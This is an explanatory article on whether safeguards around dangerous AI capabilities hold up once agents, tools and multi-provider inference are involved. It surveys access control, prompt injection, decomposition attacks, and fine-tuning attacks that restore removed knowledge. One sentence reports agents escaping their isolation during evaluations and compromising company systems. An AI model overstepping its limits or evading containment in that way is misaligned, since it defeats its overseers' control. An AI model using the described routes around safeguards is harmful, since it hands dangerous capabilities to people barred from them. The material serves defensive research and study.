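# Can security boundaries around AI capabilities survive agent scaffolds, tools and distributed inference?

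## What a boundary around an AI capability is, and how agents put it under strain

In AI safety, a capability is the ability of a model, or of a system built around one, to perform a particular type of task. Developers worry about only a few capabilities, chiefly finding software flaws that an attacker can exploit and giving practical advice on dangerous pathogens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

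A boundary is any enforced limit on who or what can use a capability, or on what the capability can reach. A company may remove the capability from the model, offer the model only to customers it has vetted, filter requests, restrict the programs the model can operate, or put the whole system on a separate network.

Such measures are easiest to picture around a chatbot, where one person sends a question to one company's server and gets an answer, and the company sees the whole exchange. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, carries it out through other programs, reads the result and chooses again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect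 to. One task may also pass through several models, companies and machines, and can easily do so without any of the companies seeing all of it.

### One task, from the phone to the cloud and back

Suppose a hospital technician uses a phone to ask an AI agent whether the ventilation controllers in their building have security flaws, and what to patch first. Each part of this hypothetical example is ordinary.

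A small model on the phone takes the request, turns the speech into text, removes the hospital's name and passes the hard part on. Its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine what the model can do, sit in the phone's memory. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights and run them on suitable hardware. A model this small is probably not very dangerous. If it were, only the phone's owner could stop its use, because the developer gave up control by letting people download it.

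The hard part goes to a large model in the cloud. This model may well be able to find an unknown flaw in the controllers' code and write a program that exploits it, which is the capability people usually have in mind. The provider can stop use of this capability by training the model to refuse, screening requests or closing the account. But the provider receives a message from a hospital technician, or from somebody who writes like one.

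The cloud model has no record of this month's flaws, so it makes a tool call, a request to an outside program, in this case a search engine. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the search and places the results in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts as scaffold every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions and the code that routes tool calls. Many developers call the same thing a harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards, but the distinction matters little for security. A scaffold can also make a model more capable of pursuing a goal by adding memory, planning and tools, as *Visibility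 into AI Agents* (2024) noted. At the search step, the dangerous knowledge may come from a web page rather than from any model's weights. The search company could withhold the page, and the author of the scaffold could withhold the search tool. The model's provider can do neither if the search runs on the technician's side.

Now the scaffold starts a sub-agent, an agent that does part of another agent's task, usually with its own separate context. In the terminal agents of *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a sub-agent begins with an empty history and has only the tools on its own list. This separation is good for security in some respects, but the sub-agent may receive only a piece of code and the instruction to find an input that crashes it. The request then no longer includes the hospital, the ventilation or the purpose, so a filter has little information to judge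 it by.

The sub-agent reads the controllers' software through a plugin, an add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions and often comes from a third party. Examples include skills for Anthropic's Claude models and add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere point out that it is much harder to establish where an agent's instructions came from than where a web browser's scripts came from.

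The results then return to the phone, where the small model merges them into a checklist. An attacker could use the same pieces to make an attack plan. Only the phone ever holds all of them, and no outsider monitors it.

Inference is running a trained model to produce an output. Distributed inference, as in this example, runs the computation behind one result on several models, devices or providers instead of one server. This causes problems for a boundary when the parts have different owners. Engineers also spread a single model over many chips in one data centre, but that changes little about who can stop what as long as one company owns the chips.

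### Inside the weights, around access, around actions

The developer can place a boundary inside the weights, so that the model either lacks the capability or has been trained to refuse. These two cases are easy to confuse from the outside, but a model that refuses still has the capability, and someone who can alter the weights may recover it. A boundary in the weights is the only one that comes with a downloaded model. Agents strain it by getting what the model lacks from a search engine, a database or a second model.

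A boundary around access controls who may send requests to a model and which requests get through, without changing the weights. Restricted releases, identity checks and content filters are boundaries of this type. They work only while the company keeps the weights on servers it controls, so an open-weight model has no such boundary once it is released. Access rules attach to a principal, which is the user, account or program in whose name a request arrives and whose permissions should apply to it. A principal's capability profile is the set of capabilities it may use. For example, the hospital's security team might have flaw-finding in its profile while the reception desk does not. Agents make it unclear whose profile applies, because a sub-agent may run under the software vendor's account instead of that of the person who typed the request. A user may also split a harmful task into requests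 that each look harmless and combine the results afterwards, which is called a decomposition attack.

A boundary around actions limits what the agent can do, such as opening files, running commands, connecting to network addresses or making payments. Permission systems, sandboxes and network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and permits only listed connections between them, all do this. Whoever runs the scaffold, the tool or the network has to enforce the boundary. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit what the agent tells its user, so an agent with no open network connections can still explain how to exploit a flaw.

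The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, categorizes safeguards slightly differently. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In its guidance for developers, AISI separates system safeguards, which apply to people who already have access, from access safeguards, which keep people out, and adds maintenance safeguards to keep the other two working over time. This division suits cases where the user is the threat, but it is less useful when the user is the victim, which is a common worry with agents. Those cases need a separate category for the boundary around actions.

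### Three ideas from the age of shared computers

Most of the thinking behind these boundaries is fifty years old. It dates from the time when many people began to share one machine.

The US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances use the same computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, found that existing defences were designed to keep strangers out, while the new danger was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run programs of any kind. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix in which each row is a user or program, each column is a thing to protect, and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

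Anderson set three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed the second, since most of it ran with the memory checks suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have failed the third, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The panel also thought little of testing by attack, because if hired intruders fail to get in, the system's security is still unknown. Much of the evidence on AI safeguards comes from this kind of testing.

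The first practical question for an agent is where to put the monitor. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an agent operating system, puts it outside the model's reasoning loop, because text that manipulates the model could otherwise subvert both the action and the check on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an unknown program. Its monitor guards the action boundary, which consists of the interfaces through which the agent reaches files, commands, the network and stored memory. The paper acknowledges that a monitor enforces only the policy it has, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that a policy captures what the user meant. Many filters used on AI systems also fail Anderson's third requirement, because they are themselves neural networks and no one can analyse them completely. They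 may still be useful, but they are not reference monitors in the 1972 sense.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles. The best known is least privilege: each program and each user should work with only the permissions that the job requires. The principle limits the damage from an error, and it shortens the list of programs to inspect when someone has misused a permission. Two of its neighbours matter here as well. Complete mediation restates Anderson's demand that the check apply to every access, and adds that the system then needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is off until a rule turns it on. (One warning about vocabulary: for Saltzer and Schroeder a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use an object. That older sense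 survives in computer security and has nothing to do with what an AI model can do.)

Least privilege fits a phone app well because the app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions and the user can accept or decline them. But an agent's tasks depend on what the user asks for. The usual result, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), is that the agent has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes treating every tool the agent can see as standing authority, and revealing the risky ones only when the task depends on them and someone has authorised their use. In the hospital, the sub-agent that reads the controllers' code would then have no way to contact the controllers.

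The third idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

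Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's own directory, since people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. A ban on writing to the billing file alone would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from both the user and the system and could not state which it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the ticket just mentioned. The user supplies a ticket for the output file, and the system supplies another for the statistics file. Each ticket both names a file and permits writing to it, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write there.

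A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. An agent that can open the technician's mail and also reads strangers' web pages is an obvious candidate. Its problem is worse than the compiler's, because a programmer could at least find the line of code that wrote the statistics and the line that wrote the debugging output. A language model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's page as one stream of text, and no line of code marks which of them a given action serves.

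### Who causes the trouble

Anderson's panel concentrated on one adversary, the malicious user. With agents, the threat can come from the user, an outsider or the agent itself, and the defences against each differ.

A user who wants to misuse the system can do so with their own permissions. The agent is following its user's instructions, so this is not a confused deputy problem. If the user also runs the scaffold, they can delete any limits in it. That leaves the boundary in the weights, the boundary around access, and whatever defences the eventual target has.

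An outsider may instead plant text in a page, a document or a plugin that the agent will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data. The user and the provider both want the attack to fail. A model that lacks knowledge of pathogens or software flaws can still forward a confidential file, so most of the protection comes from limits on the agent's actions.

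An agent can also overstep its task without anyone prompting it to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause may be a plain error or a goal that training instilled by mistake. The paper argues that this makes no difference to the monitor, because a forbidden action does no harm if the monitor blocks it. But the monitor does have to be sturdier, because it must withstand a model that probes its interfaces, just as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

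### What it means for a boundary to survive

A boundary survives or fails against a particular attacker with particular access. The result depends on how much of the capability's effect the attacker obtains, how much extra effort and money that takes, and how it compares with what is already publicly available. Calling a boundary "broken" is too vague, because it can mean that an expert extracted one usable answer after a month of trying or that anyone can do the same in an afternoon.

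The attacker and the access come first because the rest depends on them. AISI likewise advises developers to state which threat actors a safeguard claim covers and its assumptions. Someone with an ordinary account, someone who has downloaded the weights and someone who can only publish a web page face different obstacles, even when they want the same thing.

An attacker can succeed partially. For the ventilation controllers, a list of published flaws is somewhat useful to an attacker, a working exploit is much more useful, and control of the building's network is more useful still. Tests often reduce this range to an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the test defines it. That goal may be much smaller than the harm people fear. A rate per attempt also understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt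 succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A rate of 5% gives a 40% chance after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The formula is a rough guide at best, because real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and providers close accounts.

The work factor is an old measure that compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate it with four-letter passwords, which have 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker. They warned that nobody can calculate the work factor for many mechanisms, because attackers get past them by finding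 a mistake in the implementation, and no one knows how long that takes. Filters and refusals in language models share this problem. Researchers can measure how much effort past attackers spent, but this gives only an upper limit on the effort needed, and the next attack may take less.

The comparison with public alternatives is the easiest part to leave out. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies. An uplift study tries to measure the model's contribution by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. If a free model gives the same help as the one behind the boundary, the boundary may protect nobody even if it works perfectly. The baseline also moves as open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, which Casper and colleagues estimate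 takes 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A provider that keeps its cloud model from writing exploits for the hospital's controllers may therefore have given the hospital some months to patch them, provided that no other route to the same exploit is already open.

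## A dangerous capability stored in a removable part of the model

To give the hospital's security team, but not its reception desk, the ability to find software flaws, a developer could train two models, one on all its data and one on the same data without the material about software attacks. No prompt can draw out knowledge that a model never acquired, so this separation is about as strong as a boundary in the weights can be. It is also very expensive, because each new combination of capabilities requires another training run.

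Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get the same separation from a single run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each dangerous capability its own small part of the network, which the operator can switch off for some users and leave on for others. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, which did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

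### How training keeps virology in one place

Today's language models are mostly Transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a group of artificial neurons that transforms the numbers passing through. GRAM keeps one large MLP in every layer, the core, and puts small auxiliary modules beside it, one for each capability that the developer may want to withhold. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are active:

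output = *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the auxiliary modules, and each *m* is 1 or 0. The core's *m* is always 1. To withhold virology, the operator sets the virology module's *m* to 0 in every layer, and the rest of the network runs as before.

Such a switch would do little in an ordinary model, because ordinary training spreads what the model learns across all its weights. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. GRAM uses a label on each text to decide which weights the algorithm may adjust for that text. The table gives the settings for the experiments on real data.

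| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that the text adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core in half of batches |
| Unlabelled (one experiment only) | The core and all modules | Everything |

Running a randomly chosen module on some of the general text during training keeps general performance stable, whichever modules the operator later switches on. The core here is everything the modules share, including the attention mechanism and the representations of words. Training it on only some of the virology batches is a compromise. If the core never learns from virology, the virology module has less to build on, but the more it learns, the more virology knowledge remains when the module is off.

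### What the compute ratio means

Roland and colleagues measure performance by loss, the model's average error when it predicts unseen text. The same difference in loss can mean a lot in one subject and little in another, so they convert loss into training time. They train a baseline, an ordinary model that learns from all the data, and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. The compute ratio of another model on that subject is then

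compute ratio = (training step at which the baseline reached the other model's final loss) ÷ (the baseline's last training step)

If the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with virology off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. (In practice they fit a smooth curve to about a hundred measurements of the baseline's loss and read the steps off that.)

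A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology. Progress slows during training, so the model learns comparatively little in the last 4,000 steps. If loss were proportional to the number of steps to the power −0.1, for example, the baseline's loss at step 6,000 would be only about 5% above its final loss. A model without the module also can't reach a ratio near 0, because general English and general science already help it predict a virology paper. A model trained on filtered data benefits from the same general knowledge, so it is a fairer standard than zero.

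### How close GRAM comes to filtering

The first test used a model with 26 million parameters (weights), trained on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics had their own modules. Given a story opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The compute ratio averaged 0.95 on topics left on and 0.77 on topics switched off, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for separate models trained on filtered stories.

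The results on the stories also show that a developer can isolate the special topics more strongly by keeping them out of the core's training, but that this makes the model somewhat worse. When the core never learned from the four topics, their compute ratio with the modules off was 0.69, and general performance was 0.90. When the core learned from every batch, the figures rose to 0.89 and 0.97.

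For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or proprietary codebase. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on every measure. General performance and performance on subjects whose modules were left on stayed near the baseline. Switching a module off removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as leaving the texts out of training.

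Unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a finished model, did much worse. The researchers trained the model to give maximally uncertain predictions on the forbidden subject. This looked effective until they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on text from that subject, which restored most of the capability. On the stories, fine-tuning took the unlearned model from 0.84 to 0.98, nearly the baseline, while GRAM went from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering from 0.78 to 0.87.

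In the main comparison, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method, which trains one model on general text only and then fine-tunes a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each special subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once. Performance on virology held steady with all four modules active but fell with all four adapters. GRAM also handled missing labels better. In models of 400 million parameters with half the training data unlabelled, removed subjects had a compute ratio of 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under both filtering and the adapters. This may be GRAM's most useful property, because nobody has accurate labels for all of a large training set. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the entire model learns from it. Under GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such papers and seems to absorb most of what the model learns from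 them.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this absorption in selective gradient masking, a forerunner of GRAM. The method reserves a few neurons and attention heads for one unwanted subject and lets labelled texts on that subject adjust only those parts. They tested it on a small bilingual model whose reserved part was meant to hold all the Spanish. The rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, which is less than 1% as many.

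### The fine-tuning budget and the larger models

GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning depends on how much fine-tuning the attacker does. The test at 800 million parameters gave the simulated attacker 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the baseline's training data on the subject. The attacker could train on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect more fine-tuning to bring back part of the capability, even in a model trained on filtered data.

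Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then let the attacker train it until the capability was fully back. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. Their own method raised that to 92 million, seven times as many and the same as for a strictly filtered model. The attack still succeeded, with about 175 times the tokens that GRAM's test allowed. On a model this small, that much training takes hours at most on one modern chip. It would cost far more on a large model, though an attacker who can afford to run one may well be able to pay for it.

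The scaling experiment covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only virology left on. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on the removed subjects but stayed high on general text and virology. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which the removed subjects share with everything else, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject. But in their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to a developer worried about what a model can do. The larger models had only fallen further behind a baseline that improved faster.

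Resistance to fine-tuning also appeared to grow with model size, but the test became easier to pass as models grew. The attacker's half million tokens equalled about a fifth of each subject's training text at 50 million parameters and 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues point out this shrinking share. The trend might disappear if the attacker scaled up the fine-tuning along with the model. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

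Filtering needs a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM used the compute of one ordinary run. The experiment had five profiles (general knowledge alone, or general knowledge plus one of the four subjects), so GRAM reduced training compute fivefold. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a developer who wanted all of them would save more. However, each active module increases the size of the MLPs by up to a tenth.

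These experiments measured only how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether a model with its cybersecurity module off can write an exploit. The models also had no training in following instructions, and such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Some capabilities may be impossible to separate, such as finding a flaw to patch it and finding one to attack. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

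### Many profiles in one set of weights

GRAM has to be part of training from the start. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) instead adapts an existing model so that an operator can turn parts of it down. It builds on *No More, No Less* (2026), which applies least privilege inside the model and defines privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach.

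The mechanism replaces each of the large tables of numbers, or matrices, in the model's MLPs with the product of two thinner matrices, whose components have a fixed order. Each matrix can be set to its own level. At level *r* the model uses only the first *r* components, so a lower level always uses a subset of what a higher level uses. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, has 84 matrices that can be adjusted this way, and with ten levels each there are 10⁸⁴ possible configurations. A search program looks for configurations that lower the model's score on a dangerous subject without changing its scores on other subjects. The biology profile it found lowers the level of four matrices.

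These configurations form a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two elements have a meet and a join. One configuration is below another if none of its dials is set higher. The meet of two configurations takes the lower setting of each dial, and the join takes the higher. Take a made-up model with three dials that go up to 10, where biology depends on dial 1 and cybersecurity on dial 3:

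| Configuration | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile without biology | 2 | 10 | 10 | Cybersecurity |
| Profile without cybersecurity | 10 | 10 | 3 | Biology |
| Meet of the two | 2 | 10 | 3 | Neither |
| Join of the two | 10 | 10 | 10 | Both |

A user subject to both restrictions gets the lower of the two permitted levels for each capability. GRAM's modules work the same way, but with two levels per capability instead of ten.

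Vanagas and colleagues prove that the meet of two profiles preserves security if turning dials down never makes the model more accurate on the dangerous subject, an assumption they call monotone elicitation. The meet sets no dial higher than either profile does, so its accuracy on that subject cannot exceed that of either. If one profile already keeps accuracy on biology near the level of guessing, the meet does too.

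The assumption is false in general. Turning down a single dial raised accuracy on a group of questions in 383 of 2,016 cases, by up to 4.3 percentage points. However, the proof needs the assumption only between a meet and the profiles that form it. If accuracy at the meet exceeds the lower of the two profiles' accuracies by at most some amount, the guarantee weakens by at most that amount. On questions held back from the search, the largest such excess was 2.4 points, and none was statistically significant. A developer could probably accept that, but would have to measure the excess for each new combination of profiles.

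There is no corresponding guarantee for usefulness. Suppose that on every harmless question the model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one by a margin of 1.0, and that each of two profiles reduces this margin by 0.6. The model still gets everything right under either profile alone, with a margin of 0.4, but gets everything wrong at their meet, where the margin is −0.2. The effect was milder in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model. No single profile changed its score on a group of unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and international law, by more than 1.6 points, but the meet of all three profiles lowered it by 17.1.

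### How much the profiles removed

Vanagas and colleagues split each set of test questions in half before measuring anything. They used one half for the search and read the results on the other half once, at the end. The dangerous subjects came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

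| Profile without | Drop on search half (points) | Drop on held-out half (points) | Held-out accuracy, full model | Held-out accuracy, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 41.6% | 42.6% |

The profile "without biology" still answered 61% of the dangerous biology questions correctly. The formal definition of separation requires accuracy close to guessing, and none of the profiles comes near that. In SmolLM2, the drop in biology accuracy shrank from 10.1 points on the half of the questions used for the search to 6.1 on the other half. The chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 on the other. Much of what the search found was a fit to its own questions, so a developer who reported only the search half would greatly overstate how well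 the boundary works in use.

The meets tended to suppress capabilities more than the single profiles did. For biology and cybersecurity together, scores on the held-out half dropped by 5.0 and 1.8 points, both more than with the matching profile alone. But perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 22%, well over the researchers' 10% limit. The deeper suppression across combinations supports the theorem as a description of how restrictions add up, but the restrictions themselves were very weak. This is probably because the gates act on knowledge that ordinary training has already spread through the model, while GRAM controls where the knowledge goes during training.

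### Two users, or one agent with two keys

When people work together, the relevant configuration is the join, which is the lowest configuration that includes everything any of them can reach. If one user has the profile without biology and another has the profile without cybersecurity, they can send each question to whichever profile is better at it and share the answers, so on every subject they do at least as well as the better of the two. In the made-up example, the join is the full model. It was also the full model in the Qwen3 experiment, because the biology and cybersecurity profiles turned down entirely different dials.

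Now suppose the hospital buys an orchestrating agent, a program that divides a task among sub-agents and merges their answers. The laboratory has access to the profile without cybersecurity and the IT department to the profile without biology, and the agent holds the keys to both so that staff don't have to choose between them. It sends biology questions with the laboratory's key and code questions with the IT department's, and collects the answers in one context. The agent then has the same combined access as a coalition of the two users. No one needs to conspire, because dividing questions and merging answers is the agent's normal job.

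Whether this breaches the boundary depends on who is asking. Vanagas and colleagues require a coalition to lack only those capabilities that all its members must lack. The laboratory may use biology and the IT department may use cybersecurity, so neither capability is forbidden to both, and the definition allows them to have both together. A receptionist may use neither. But when the receptionist types a request into the same agent, the gateway, which checks each request's identity and selects a profile, still receives a valid key on every call. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who has none.

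The lattice could be used to repair this. Each call would carry the identity of the person who started the task, and the gateway would apply the meet of that person's profile and the profile the agent requested. The receptionist would then get 2, 10 and 3 on the dials whichever key the agent used. Vanagas and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments give each principal one fixed profile. Applying a meet can also make usefulness collapse without warning. The repair would not stop two employees from each asking a permitted question and combining the answers.

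Besides choosing the better profile for each question, an orchestrator can also pass one profile's answer to the other, ask for corrections and repeat this many times. The coalition theorem gives a minimum for what pooled outputs achieve but no maximum, and Vanagas and colleagues leave open how well their gates work when the questioner adapts.

Security researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. They wanted systems to satisfy non-interference, which means that nothing a user with high clearance does changes what a user with low clearance sees. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each have such a property and lose it when connected. He suspected that feedback between the systems was the cause, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback. McLean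 (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found the same pattern for a wider family of confidentiality properties, most of which survive when one system simply feeds another but not, in general, when outputs return as inputs. One exception is restrictiveness, a stricter property that McCullough described in 1990, which survives when secure systems are connected.

These theorems concern leaks between users, so they don't apply directly to what a model can do. But an orchestrator that passes answers back and forth between two profiles is a feedback connection, and testing each profile separately gives only weak evidence about the pair. A developer would need to test an agent that has access to both profiles.

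### Where the guarantees stop

Vanagas and colleagues limit all their claims to users who can only send queries, not access the weights, and whom the gateway has identified correctly. With agents, the identity condition is the hardest to meet, because the gateway assigns a profile by key, even when the key is stolen, the account is shared, or a sub-agent is using a vendor's account. Neither method can detect a misidentified user, because both act only after the gateway has selected a profile.

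Some providers let customers change a hosted model's weights by fine-tuning it on their own examples. Vanagas and colleagues state that their gates do not withstand changes to the weights. GRAM does withstand them when its module has been deleted, at least up to the half million tokens in the test. A provider that sells fine-tuning would therefore have to delete the unwanted modules from the customer's copy, rather than just switch them off, and limit what the customer can train on.

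The difference is greatest when a developer publishes the weights. A gated model's file contains the whole model, so anyone who downloads it can turn every component fully on. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) raises this objection to varying how many components a model uses, a technique that protects nothing once the weights are published. A GRAM file with all its modules is no safer. In the 800-million-parameter model, changing the virology module's multiplier from 0 to 1 brought the compute ratio on virology to about 0.98. But if the developer deletes the module before publishing, an attacker has to put the knowledge back, either by fine-tuning the model or by giving it documents to read, which worked on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

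## A model kept ignorant, then given a search tool

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can also leave dangerous texts out of the training data, so there is no module to delete. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested how well this works for biology. They trained language models from scratch on filtered data, tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and then gave the models the relevant papers to read.

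### A filter that costs less than 1% of training

The training data consisted of about 500 million documents, mostly web pages, which is far too many to check with a large model. The filter therefore starts with a list of 6,178 terms, mainly from virology and laboratory work. A language model extracted them from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small neural network, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then screen the rest and reject those that look dangerous. Building and running both stages added at most 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

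In a test on labelled papers and web pages, the word list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. The "weak" filter added the neural network in the final phase only, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

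To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which Vanagas and colleagues tried their profiles. A model can beat guessing on this test without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the answer options alone. The researchers dropped those 405 questions. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the four options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

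| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because the options still give clues. The unfiltered model was not strong either, so these results are weak evidence of how much a filter would lower a leading model's performance.

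Filtering training data may remove more capability from larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out single tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering out whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better as models grew.

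A partial filter may have no measurable effect. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for two open-weight models released in 2025, describes a pretraining filter for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size. They compared the larger model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found no substantial difference in biology.

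### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the labelled papers, including the sources of the exam questions, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is nearly 600 times the budget in GRAM's test. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

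One of those defences is circuit-breaking, which alters a finished model. It trains small add-ons that leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text but scramble it on text about the forbidden subject. Before any tampering, circuit-breaking suppressed the model's knowledge of the forbidden biology about as well as filtering did. A little fine-tuning undid it, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models learned nothing about the subject from fine-tuning on the same articles.

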